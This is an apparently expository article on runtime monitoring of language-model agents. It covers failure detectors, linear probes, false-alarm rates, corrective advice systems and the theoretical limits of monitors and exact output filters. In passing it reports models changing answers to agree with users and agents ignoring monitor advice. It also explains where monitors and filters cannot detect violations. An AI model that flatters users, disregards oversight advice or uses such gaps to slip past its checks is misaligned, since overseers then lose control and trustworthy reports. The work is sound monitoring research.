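MASC was tested on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents in which people have marked the decisive error. Its AUROC for single steps was 0.78 for hand-designed teams and 0.76 for automatically generated ones. The best alternative, a classifier trained on labelled errors, reached 0.73 and 0.67. MASC's AUROC fell to about 0.69 when it also received the correct answer to the task, so it apparently can't use an answer to check the work. It identified the exact step in only about 21 per cent of cases. The published version reports gains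 of up to 7.8 percentage points over other detectors, slightly less than the 2025 version did, and adds gains on a second benchmark.

Shen and colleagues also attached MASC to four kinds of team: a chain, a fully connected group, a random network and a debate. Average accuracy rose by about 1.3 percentage points. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so the trial did not cover other models.

### Linear probes and what they carry over

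A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, a researcher chooses a layer and records its activations *x* for a few hundred labelled examples. Training then finds a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w* · *x* + *b* is positive for one label and negative for the other.

The simplest version sets *w* to the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) before failures and (1, 2) before successes. Then *w* is (2, −1), and *b* = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new example at (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is on the failure side. A real layer has thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes almost no time.

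Whether a probe still works on a new model depends on how closely the two models are related and on what the probe detects. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's output. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the unchanged probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.011 on the main test set and sometimes rose. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded alarming, and this weakness carried over to the successors.

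For unrelated models, the probe must be translated, because their activations may not even have the same number of dimensions. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. They tested 30 pairings of six models from four families. Probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether it is unsafe, kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of their above-chance accuracy.

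Probes for the model's own behaviour did worse. One type of probe, which predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, fell from an AUROC of 0.82 on the original model to 0.62 after translation. The simpler averaging version fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the reason is that models differ in when they give in to the user, whereas an unsafe prompt is unsafe whichever model receives it. Most agent failures also depend on how the model behaves, so a translated failure probe may partly predict the old host's failures.

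Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe wherever the original labelled texts are still available. A translated probe only matched a new one trained on about 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. An operator who can label a few dozen runs may therefore have little reason to translate an old one.

The evidence on transfer between tasks is thinner. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a somewhat more complex probe was trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and reached 67.8 per cent accuracy on a harder set. Further training on 19 of the harder questions didn't improve its accuracy. The questions in both sets had four choices, so the two sets differ much less than web research and programming do. *The cognitive companion* (2026), which describes an add-on monitor with a probe, lists transfer to new tasks and to new models as open questions.

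*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the probe in a model that reads the transcript afterwards, and trains the probe to find the failing step. This could avoid part of the problem, because the reading model can stay the same when the host changes, though the probe might still need new examples if the new host makes different errors. It would also allow probes to monitor closed models.

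### Asking the agent how confident it is

An agent can also report at each step how likely it is to succeed, and a monitor can use these reports with only black-box access. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected such reports from five open models on difficult research questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 and was more informative than token probabilities. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and even at 90 per cent of the run none reached 0.70.

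They attribute this to agents changing direction. On one web-search benchmark, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87 per cent of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence halfway through a run may apply to a search the agent is about to give up. In command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less often, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

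Reported confidence was also much too high. Halfway through, it averaged 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of runs succeeded. An operator can partly correct for this by choosing a suitable threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But the threshold may not suit another host. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that web search and similar tools make agents overconfident, so adding a tool could make the threshold unsuitable.

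In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues describe models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as generally weak to moderate. Some models do better than people on particular tasks, and long reasoning can make self-assessment worse even as it improves the answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations to predict success before the model begins its answer, and finds signs that long reasoning also makes this information harder to extract.

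Training can improve an agent's reports of its own confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent at each step according to how well its stated confidence matches the eventual outcome. One such reward is 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability of success and *y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent's average reward is highest when it reports the true probability. The paper reports that this training turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal. However, the method requires retraining the host, which the builder of an attached monitor usually can't do.

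### Failing runs and hard tasks

Some detectors appear to predict failure very early. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round of a text-based crafting game. Such figures usually combine runs of many tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show why that can mislead.

In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second once. A "detector" that ignores the runs gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in 81 pairs, the success has the higher score in one, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because all ten attempts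 have the same score.

In the study's single-model collections, more than 99.9 per cent of the pairs used to calculate the usual combined score compared different tasks. On runs of the same task by the same model, early detectors, including probes on hidden activations, had an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.55. In one collection the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but in another it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. A high combined score can help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is poor evidence that a monitor can detect when a particular run is going wrong. The 0.85 for final confidence also combines tasks, so part of it may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

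### How many alarms are false

Even a detector that responds to the run can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. In simulation, Dubey's detector caught about 71 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of successful runs. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 runs fail, it would raise 71 true alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 fail, it would raise about 7 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about seven in eight alarms would be false.

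The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. The false-alarm rates in the last two rows follow from each detector's reported precision and the share of failures in its test. In the TrajAD test, for example, half of the runs were faulty. Out of 100 runs, the judge would flag about 41 of the 50 faulty ones. Its precision of 83 per cent implies that it would also flag 8 or 9 of the 50 healthy ones, a false-alarm rate of about 17 per cent.

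| Detector | Detection | False alarms | If 100 of 1,000 runs fail | If 10 of 1,000 runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy-run detector, simulated | 71% | 5% | 71 true, 45 false | 7 true, 50 false |
| Healthy-run detector, live agent | 54% | 17% | 54 true, 153 false | 5 true, 168 false |
| TrajAD | 82% | 17% | 82 true, 153 false | 8 true, 168 false |
| Final stated confidence below 90% | 76% | 17% | 76 true, 153 false | 8 true, 168 false |

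With a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, true alarms outnumber false ones only if the share of failing runs is above *f*/(*f* + *d*). This threshold is 6.6 per cent for the simulated detector and 24 per cent for the same detector on a live agent. The problem is hard to see on benchmarks because agents fail so often on them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent across seven agent frameworks, and at such rates most alarms from any of these detectors would be true. As agents become more reliable, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms will be false.

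A small test can't show that a detector is accurate enough for a host that rarely fails. Dubey's fixed checks raised no false alarms in the 64 later healthy runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the sign reader's 20 foggy images. At that rate, they would raise about 45 false alarms in 990 healthy runs.

A second check on each alarm can reduce false alarms here too, as it did for OmegaGen's watchdogs. If the Gemini judge reviewed the simulated detector's alarms in the case with 10 failures, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 4 true and 3 false alarms would remain. These alarms would be far more useful, but the pair would miss about 6 of the failures. It might miss more in practice, because both must detect a failure for the alarm to remain, and Dubey found that the judge and the detector are good at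 detecting different kinds of failure.

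## When a warning improves the host's performance

A monitor can be right that a run is failing and still make no difference to how the run ends. For a warning to improve the host's results, three conditions must hold:

1. The warning reaches the host's decision, so that the host could act differently because of it.
2. The host can use the warning to do better.
3. Over many runs, the failures that the monitor prevents outnumber the good runs that its needless interruptions spoil.

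Forced interventions such as blocking meet the first condition by design, but advice may not.

### Counting rescued and spoiled runs

Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without the monitor, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of detected failures that the intervention turns into successes. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *s* the chance that an interruption spoils a run that would have succeeded. The monitor then changes the host's success rate by

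*pdr* − (1 − *p*)*fs*.

Suppose the monitor detects 70 per cent of failures and repairs 40 per cent of those it detects. It also interrupts 5 per cent of healthy runs with false alarms, and half of those runs then fail.

| Out of 1,000 runs | If 20% would fail | If 5% would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 140 | 35 |
| Failures repaired | 56 | 14 |
| False alarms | 40 | 48 |
| Good runs spoiled | 20 | 24 |
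| Change in success rate | +3.6 points | −1.0 point |

The same monitor helps the first host and harms the second. It has no net effect when the share of runs that fail, *p*, equals *fs*/(*dr* + *fs*), which is 8.2 per cent here. True alarms outnumber false ones once more than 6.7 per cent of runs fail, so between 6.7 and 8.2 per cent, most alarms are right but the host still performs worse than it would without the monitor.

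Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *The Intervention Paradox*, but combine *dr* into one rate and *fs* into another. They trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

Without the monitor, three agents succeeded on 57 to 70 per cent of questions that require facts from several documents, and no version of the monitor improved any agent's success rate. Even with the least harmful version, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 to 38.5 per cent. On simulated household tasks, the warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from only 5.8 per cent to 8.6 per cent.

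Better detection would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on the document questions. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

### Modules that the host learned to ignore

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tests the first condition in detail. The host is a small reinforcement learner that moves around a ring-shaped world with five food sources and two predators. It gains 1 point when it eats and loses 5 when a predator catches it. Xie scored each version by the amount of food it ate per death, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

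The host's network has a fast, a medium and a slow level. Xie added three self-monitoring modules:

- A metacognition module estimates the agent's confidence, measures how far its internal state differs from what the module predicted, and divides attention among the three levels.
- A self-model predicts the agent's internal state five steps ahead.
- A duration module estimates how much is happening and adjusts how heavily the agent weighs future rewards.

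In the first design, the modules were add-ons. The network received their outputs as extra inputs but didn't have to use them. In training runs of up to 50,000 steps, agents with the add-ons never performed significantly better than an agent without modules.

Xie found that the modules' outputs had become almost constant. The confidence estimate, which ranges from 0 to 1, had a median standard deviation of 0.0024 across the 20 runs. The attention weights didn't shift even when the agent died, and the duration module changed the weight on future rewards by less than 0.03 per cent. Altering the confidence value by 0.5 barely changed the agent's choice of action, direct evidence that it was ignoring the signal. Xie's explanation is that the modules computed their outputs from internal states that the agent could already use, so it had no reason to rely on them.

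Xie then made the modules part of the agent's decision-making. Confidence set how much the agent explored, surprise determined when the three levels exchanged information, and the self-model's predictions fed directly into the part of the network that chooses actions. The main test used a changing world with noisy observations. Predators alternated between fast and slow phases, and 30 per cent of the food was poisonous but looked normal.

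| Version | Ordinary world, 50,000 steps | Changing world, 10,000 steps | Changing world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Modules on the decision path | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Larger network, no modules | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |

In the long test in the changing world, the new design beat the add-ons by 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the two designs were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.06). The new design beat having no modules by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.67). The add-ons did worse than no modules by 0.49 standard deviations, which could also be chance (*p* = 0.14).

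The experiment is convincing evidence that a module can learn to predict well and still have no effect on its host, but weak evidence that moving the module helps. The new design's advantage over the add-ons did not appear in the shorter test in the same world. Extra capacity could also explain the improvement, because the new design doubled the number of inputs to the part that chooses actions, and the larger network without modules scored highest. The networks had fewer than 40,000 parameters, and Xie leaves open whether self-monitoring would help in richer environments.

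### Advice that the host cannot use

Unlike Xie's learner, language-model agents can read plain-language advice without being trained to, but they can still ignore it. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Meta attached to its coding agents. A second model examines the transcript every few steps and adds advice when the agent is looping, misusing tools or departing from its instructions. In a sample of cases where the agent didn't recover, it had ignored the advice in 37 per cent. In another 19 per cent, the tools or the programming environment had broken down, so following the advice might not have been enough.

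More detailed advice doesn't reliably solve this. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with a short explanation of the problem, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7 to 54 per cent, still below the 57 per cent it achieved unaided. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent.

The need for advice may also depend on the task. *The cognitive companion* tested its monitors on six tasks, with three runs per condition. It reports benefits on open-ended tasks but either no effect or harm on structured ones, such as choosing a database. This was a small feasibility test in which the host model graded its own work, and one of the two structured tasks improved with both versions of the monitor, which fits the reported pattern poorly. Advice did not improve quality in two smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

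### LivePlan, a monitor for programming agents

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, report much larger gains. Their monitor, LivePlan, attaches to SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported bugs. Fixed rules decide when the agent needs help, and a stronger language model decides what to advise:

1. Before each action, the monitor adds the proposed step to a graph of the agent's actions and to a list of phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, editing and validating.
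2. It checks for ten warning signs. Some are serious, such as submitting a fix without testing it or going round in a loop. Others may be harmless, such as spending more than seven steps in one phase.
3. If it finds one, it prepares a standard message. If at least five steps have passed since the last call to the stronger model, it asks that model for specific advice on the next step instead.
4. For a serious sign it rejects the action and gives the agent the advice, up to five times in a row. Otherwise it lets the action proceed and adds the advice afterwards.

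Liu and colleagues compared this with two reduced versions. One kept the rules but sent only standard messages, and the other dropped the rules and consulted the stronger model every five steps. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a difficult benchmark.

| Host model | Unaided | Standard messages | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
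| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

On an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan added 5 to 11 points.

The third condition explains LivePlan's advantage over regular advice, since the rules helped mainly by not disrupting runs that were already going well. Across the three models, advice every five steps turned 99 failures into successes and 44 successes into failures. LivePlan turned 92 failures into successes and only 11 successes into failures.

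Much of the total gain came from the stronger model. With Gemini, advice every five steps already added 13 of the 15 points. An operator might do better by using the stronger model as the host, but the comparison doesn't include that setup.

Some of the rescued and spoiled runs also reflect normal variation between an agent's attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 80 to 88 per cent of tasks where two unaided runs had the same outcome. LivePlan's gains fell to between 3.4 and 9.9 points, and its lead over regular advice fell to between 0.5 and 3.2 points. These figures may understate the benefit, because the selection removes borderline tasks, where advice could matter most. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated paired runs for future evaluations.

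### Errors that agents correct themselves

In the benefit formula, a healthy run is one that would succeed without the monitor, even if the agent makes an error. So a monitor can detect a real error and still interrupt needlessly if the agent was about to correct it.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents correct their own errors. They collected 1,259 recordings of unmonitored agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models independently marked each error and whether the agent later resolved it, and three researchers checked the labels. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors.

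| | Desktop and browser tasks | Website tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Corrected unaided | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The correction rate also varied by model. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6 per cent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 corrected 60.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9 per cent. A monitor that suits one model may therefore interrupt its successor too often.

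If a monitor gave advice at every error in the desktop and browser tasks, about 55 per cent of its interventions would concern errors that the agent was going to correct anyway. Waiting two steps would lower that share to about 38 per cent. Out of 100 errors, the agent would already have corrected about 27, and it would never correct 45 of the remaining 73. Waiting makes sense for a wrong click, but not for an action that the agent can't undo, such as a payment.

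An agent that corrects one error may still fail the task. Agents completed 60 per cent of tasks when they corrected every error, but only 18 per cent when they corrected some, about the same as when they corrected none (20.6 per cent). Part of this difference may arise because errors are easier to correct in easy tasks. Still, a monitor that repairs only one of two serious errors may not improve the host's performance.

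Given these recovery rates, an evaluation has to include runs without advice. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sentry* for a monitor that retrieves lessons from earlier recoveries when it detects a failure. They took 200 points at which the monitor had intervened and continued the run twice from each, once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5 per cent of cases with advice and 33.5 per cent without. The advice therefore added 27 percentage points, less than half the recovery rate with advice. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

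Nanda and colleagues report that Meta's agents recovered in 91 per cent of the cases in which the monitor intervened once, but they give no comparable figure for agents that received no advice. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that this figure covers only the next 15 steps, not the whole task. In a more informative test, Meta switched the monitor on for half of its users' traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent, and engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often. These averages include the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the improvements would be modest even if the advice worked well.

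### Interrupting too early

In the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, when it would otherwise have succeeded at once. After the monitor undid a correct answer, the agent often began an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms. For Qwen-3-8B, a simple rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step did about as well as the trained predictor at its best setting. The agent succeeded 53 per cent of the time with the rule, 54 per cent with the predictor and 57 per cent with neither.

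One of LivePlan's failures may also be a case of bad timing. MiniMax-M2.5 had spent many steps reading code when the monitor advised it at step 14 to start editing. The advice correctly listed all five parts of the fix, but the agent later reversed one of them and submitted an incomplete solution. Without the monitor, it read until step 24 and then fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent not following the advice, but ten more steps of reading might have given it the understanding it needed to do so.

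A warning can also come too late. In all 244 runs that LivePlan rescued on the two benchmarks, its first intervention came in the first third of the run. In one run with advice every five steps, the suggestion to edit the code arrived after the agent had decided to submit.

A monitor could try to predict which errors an agent will need help to correct. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that uses up to five steps of history ending at the error. It identified 59 to 75 per cent of the errors that the agents failed to correct, depending on the model, and about 70 per cent of its predictions that an agent would not recover were right. They didn't test whether acting on these predictions improves results.

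The available intervention may not fix an error, even one the agent won't correct on its own. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one intervention, making an agent look at its surroundings again. They ran Qwen3-14B on simulated household tasks and continued each run from the same state with and without the extra look. Among 93 runs that contained no planted error and succeeded without the extra look, adding it spoiled six. After the researchers replaced an observation with one from two steps earlier, an immediate extra look rescued 17 of 106 runs and spoiled 10.

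Xiao and colleagues then trained a monitor to estimate the chance of success with and without the extra look, and to intervene only if the expected gain was large enough. Over 300 new runs, it rescued 11 and spoiled two, raising the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent. A monitor that only detected errors, and intervened about as often, raised the rate by 2 percentage points. The difference between the two monitors could be due to chance, so the value of also predicting the gain remains uncertain.

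An operator can estimate the balance for a particular host by running the same tasks with and without the monitor. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. Their pilot correctly predicted a gain for Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks, where the agent failed 89 per cent of the time, above the break-even rate of about 82 per cent. A pilot of this size is less useful for a reliable host. If the host fails 5 per cent of the time, 50 tasks will contain only two or three failures, too few to estimate what share the monitor can repair.

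## What cannot be decided while a system is running

Some questions stay open however long a monitor runs, because it receives only the part of a run that has already happened, and what the host does next can still change the answer. This differs from the uncertainty that a small sample, such as a pilot of 50 tasks, may leave, which a larger sample would help reduce.

### Good and bad prefixes

The part of a run that a monitor has received so far is a *prefix*. A monitor that knows nothing about its host has to treat every continuation as possible. A prefix is *good* for a property if every infinite continuation satisfies the property, and *bad* if none does. The monitor's verdict is "satisfied" for a good prefix and "violated" for a bad one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) introduced three-valued verdicts for rules about the order of events,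 including rules that also mention time. The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final because a good or bad prefix stays so however it is extended.

Consider four rules for an agent that manages files and handles requests:

| Rule | What refutes it | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Every deletion has its own earlier approval | A deletion without one | Nothing |
| The agent responds at least once | Nothing | The first response |
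| Every request eventually gets an answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent keeps responding for ever | Nothing | Nothing |

The deletion rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by stopping the run. No run can confirm the rule, because the next deletion may lack an approval. If one approval covered all later deletions, however, the first approval would confirm the rule permanently.

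*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a short proof that the rule that every request is eventually followed by an answer never gets a verdict. After any prefix, the run breaks the rule if only requests follow, and satisfies it if only answers follow, since every earlier request then has an answer after it. Both continuations are always possible, so no prefix is good or bad.

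The fourth rule, that the agent keeps responding for ever, fails in a similar way. A monitor can confirm by counting that the agent has responded at least ten times, or a million, but no finite count can confirm that it will respond for ever, because it may stop after any response. The monitor cannot show that the rule has been broken either, because an agent that has been silent for a week may resume.

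### What "monitorable" means

Bollig calls a property *monitorable* if, after every prefix, some finite continuation would produce a final verdict. A prefix is *ugly* if no finite continuation would produce one. The deletion rule is monitorable because an unapproved deletion could happen at any time. The rule about requests is not, because all its prefixes are ugly. If engineers have a finite-state model of the host and write the property in a standard temporal logic, a program can decide in advance whether the property is monitorable.

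A monitorable rule may never get a verdict. On a healthy host, a monitor for the deletion rule reports "undecided" forever. Joining the deletion rule and the rule about requests with "and" also produces a monitorable rule, since an unapproved deletion would refute it at any point. Yet a monitor for the combined rule never reaches a verdict on a host that ignores every request and deletes nothing.

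A stricter definition, in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026), excludes this case because it requires a monitor that detects every violation or every satisfaction, and the combined rule allows neither. Amjad and colleagues describe a much weaker version that requires only one good or bad prefix. An example that meets it is the rule that the agent's second event is a successful self-test or the agent keeps responding forever. If the second event is a successful self-test, the monitor can confirm the rule. Otherwise it can never reach a verdict, and there is no point in keeping it running. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) argues that partial monitors for such properties are still worth having. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) treats the definitions as a spectrum, in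 which those that demand fewer guarantees count more properties as monitorable. A monitor for a "monitorable" property may therefore miss some violations, and it helps to ask which ones before adopting it.

### Time limits, assumptions and provisional verdicts

The simplest way to get a verdict is to replace "eventually" with a time limit, as with the seller who must provide a service after payment. In an example from Amara and colleagues, a monitor can report a violation as soon as five time units pass without an answer.

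They also prove a general result that explains why this works. It applies to rules written using only "not", "and" and "eventually" (or its relative "until"), and it depends on how many negations apply to each "eventually" without a time limit. If every count is odd, a monitor can detect all violations, and if every count is even, it can detect all satisfactions. "No error ever occurs" becomes "not eventually an error", which has one negation, so a monitor can detect all violations. The rule about requests becomes "not eventually (a request and not eventually an answer)". One negation applies to the first "eventually" and two to the second, so the result guarantees neither. With a time limit on the answer, only the first "eventually" counts, so a monitor can detect all violations.

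The time limit changes the rule. An answer after six seconds breaks the new rule but not the old one, so somebody has to choose a limit that healthy runs seldom exceed. The monitor also needs its own timer, because a host that has stopped sending events can't trigger the check.

Assumptions about the host can make a verdict possible without a change to the rule. They exclude continuations that the host can't produce, and those that remain may all lead to the same verdict. Suppose the developers guarantee that the host does nothing more after it logs "shutdown". The rule is then violated if a request is still open at shutdown and satisfied if none is. This makes the rule monitorable for this host, provided the host can always shut down. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) reports experiments in which assumptions led to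 earlier verdicts and allowed monitoring of events that the monitor couldn't observe. But a false assumption can produce a false verdict. If an update lets the host answer old requests after a restart, the monitor will report violations that never happened. Developers also have to check the assumption for each new host.

A third possibility is a verdict that can change. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split "undecided" into "will possibly violate" and "will possibly conform". For the rule about requests, the provisional verdict is negative while a request is open and positive once an answer arrives, so a trace of request, answer, request would give negative, positive, negative. Such a verdict could be useful on an operator's screen, but it is a poor basis for an intervention, because even a request that will be answered starts with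 a negative verdict.

### Rules about several runs

Suppose an agent drafts replies to loan applicants and has access to their medical records, which must not influence its decisions. In one run, the record mentions an illness and the agent refuses the loan. Even a complete trace of every internal step might not show whether the agent would have decided differently if the record had not mentioned the illness, because that depends on a run that did not take place.

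*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a condition on a system's whole set of runs. Many secrecy rules are hyperproperties, and so is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second. A monitor can't show that a system violates this requirement, however slow the runs so far, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down.

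Some hyperproperties can be refuted. For example, one strict secrecy rule requires that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they continue to look the same. If two loan applications differ only in the medical record and the agent grants one and refuses the other, the pair refutes the rule. No number of matching pairs can confirm it, because the next pair may differ. The monitor has to keep earlier runs for comparison. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) provides algorithms for runs that arrive side by side or one after another, and ways to reduce the memory needed.

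A wrapper could also create the second run itself, by giving a copy of the host the same application with a blank medical record. This idea works in general for proofs, because Clarkson and Schneider prove that if *k* runs are always enough to expose a violation, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For a live monitor, two copies double the computation, and the second copy must not send emails or make payments. Copies of a language model would also have to share their random choices, or their replies could differ for reasons unrelated to the record.

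Allowing for randomness makes the rule much harder to check. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the weaker rule that the secret must not affect which outputs are possible. Another system always outputs the secret, which breaks this rule. But each of its runs could also have come from the first system, so no collection of runs can prove the violation. Statistics can still provide strong evidence, but this requires probabilities, which the rule doesn't specify. If the first system chose each option a third of the time, its output would match the secret in two-thirds of runs, and the probability of twenty matches in a row would be only about 0.03 per cent.

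Other rules require every run to have a partner. Under *opacity*, for example, each run must look to outsiders like some run that began in a public state. A monitor can't report a violation, because a missing partner may appear later, and it can't confirm the rule, because a later run may have no partner. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues prove exactly when this happens for one broad class of rules in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019). Each rule in the class requires every run to have a partner whose state matches its own at every step, according to some comparison. Such a rule is non-monitorable if and only if some state doesn't match itself and every state matches at least one state. If every state matched itself, each run could be its own partner and the rule would always hold. If some state matched nothing, a single run containing it would refute the rule.

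Knowledge of the host can again allow the monitor to reach a verdict. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that calls a *generator*, a function that constructs candidate partners for the observed run. For opacity, the generator must cover every run that can start in a public state. If none of the candidates looks like the observed run, no real partner exists and the monitor can report a violation. Someone has to write the generator for each host. The monitor may raise false alarms if the generator omits real runs, and it will miss violations if the generator includes many impossible ones.

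Stucki and colleagues use the host's code instead. Their example is data minimization, the principle in European privacy law that a program should collect only the data it needs. In their version, a program breaks the rule if two values of one input always give the same output when the other inputs are unchanged. A form that asks for a full date of birth only to check that the applicant is over 18 breaks it, because the first and second of January 1980 always have the same effect. A monitor that sees only inputs and outputs can't establish this when the possible inputs are unlimited, because some untried combination might make the dates matter. Their monitor collects pairs of inputs from real runs and uses a program analyser to check whether any such combination exists. The analyser can't always find the answer, so the monitor is sometimes inconclusive.

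### Two theorems about exact enforcement

The analyser's difficulty is a separate limit that remains even if the monitor has full access to the host. A deterministic program's code and input determine whether it stops or runs for ever, but no algorithm can work out the answer for every program. This is the halting problem, which Stucki and colleagues use as an example of a property that is monitorable in principle but for which nobody can build a monitor.

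Amer and colleagues apply the same kind of limit to filters on language models. A filter is a wrapper that receives a prompt and the model's finished output, then blocks or releases the output. It is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden text and releases every other. A set is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether a given item belongs to the set. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable. This matches their theorem that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden finite traces is decidable.

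The proof of the theorem about filters has two directions. If *B* is decidable, the filter runs the deciding algorithm on each output and blocks the output if the answer is yes. For the other direction, suppose an exact filter exists and someone wants to know whether a text *w* is forbidden:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until it produces *w*. This search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
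2. Give the filter *w* and the prompt that produced it.
3. If the filter blocks *w*, the text is forbidden, and otherwise it is permitted.

These steps form an algorithm that decides *B*. So if *B* is undecidable, there is no exact filter.

It also follows that every filter for an undecidable *B* makes infinitely many errors. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them and correct the filter's answer on each, which would make it exact. A filter that releases nothing forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts. This is still true if the filter is a language model. Randomness doesn't help either, as Amer and colleagues prove that any randomized filter that always finishes is wrong at least half the time on some output.

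### Naming an action or judging a text

Whether these theorems matter to an operator depends on what the rule forbids. A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for them. A rule that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Rules about what a program would do are also undecidable. Suppose a filter must block exactly those programs that would delete a file when run. Take any program *e*, and write a new program that runs *e* without touching any files and then, if *e* stops, deletes one. The new program deletes a file if and only if *e* stops, so an exact filter would solve the halting problem.

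A monitor lets the program run and stops it when it tries to delete a file, so the monitor doesn't need to predict the attempt. This method is exact if the monitor can intercept every deletion. For an agent with tools, controlling deletions at the tool call is therefore better than judging in advance the code that might cause them.

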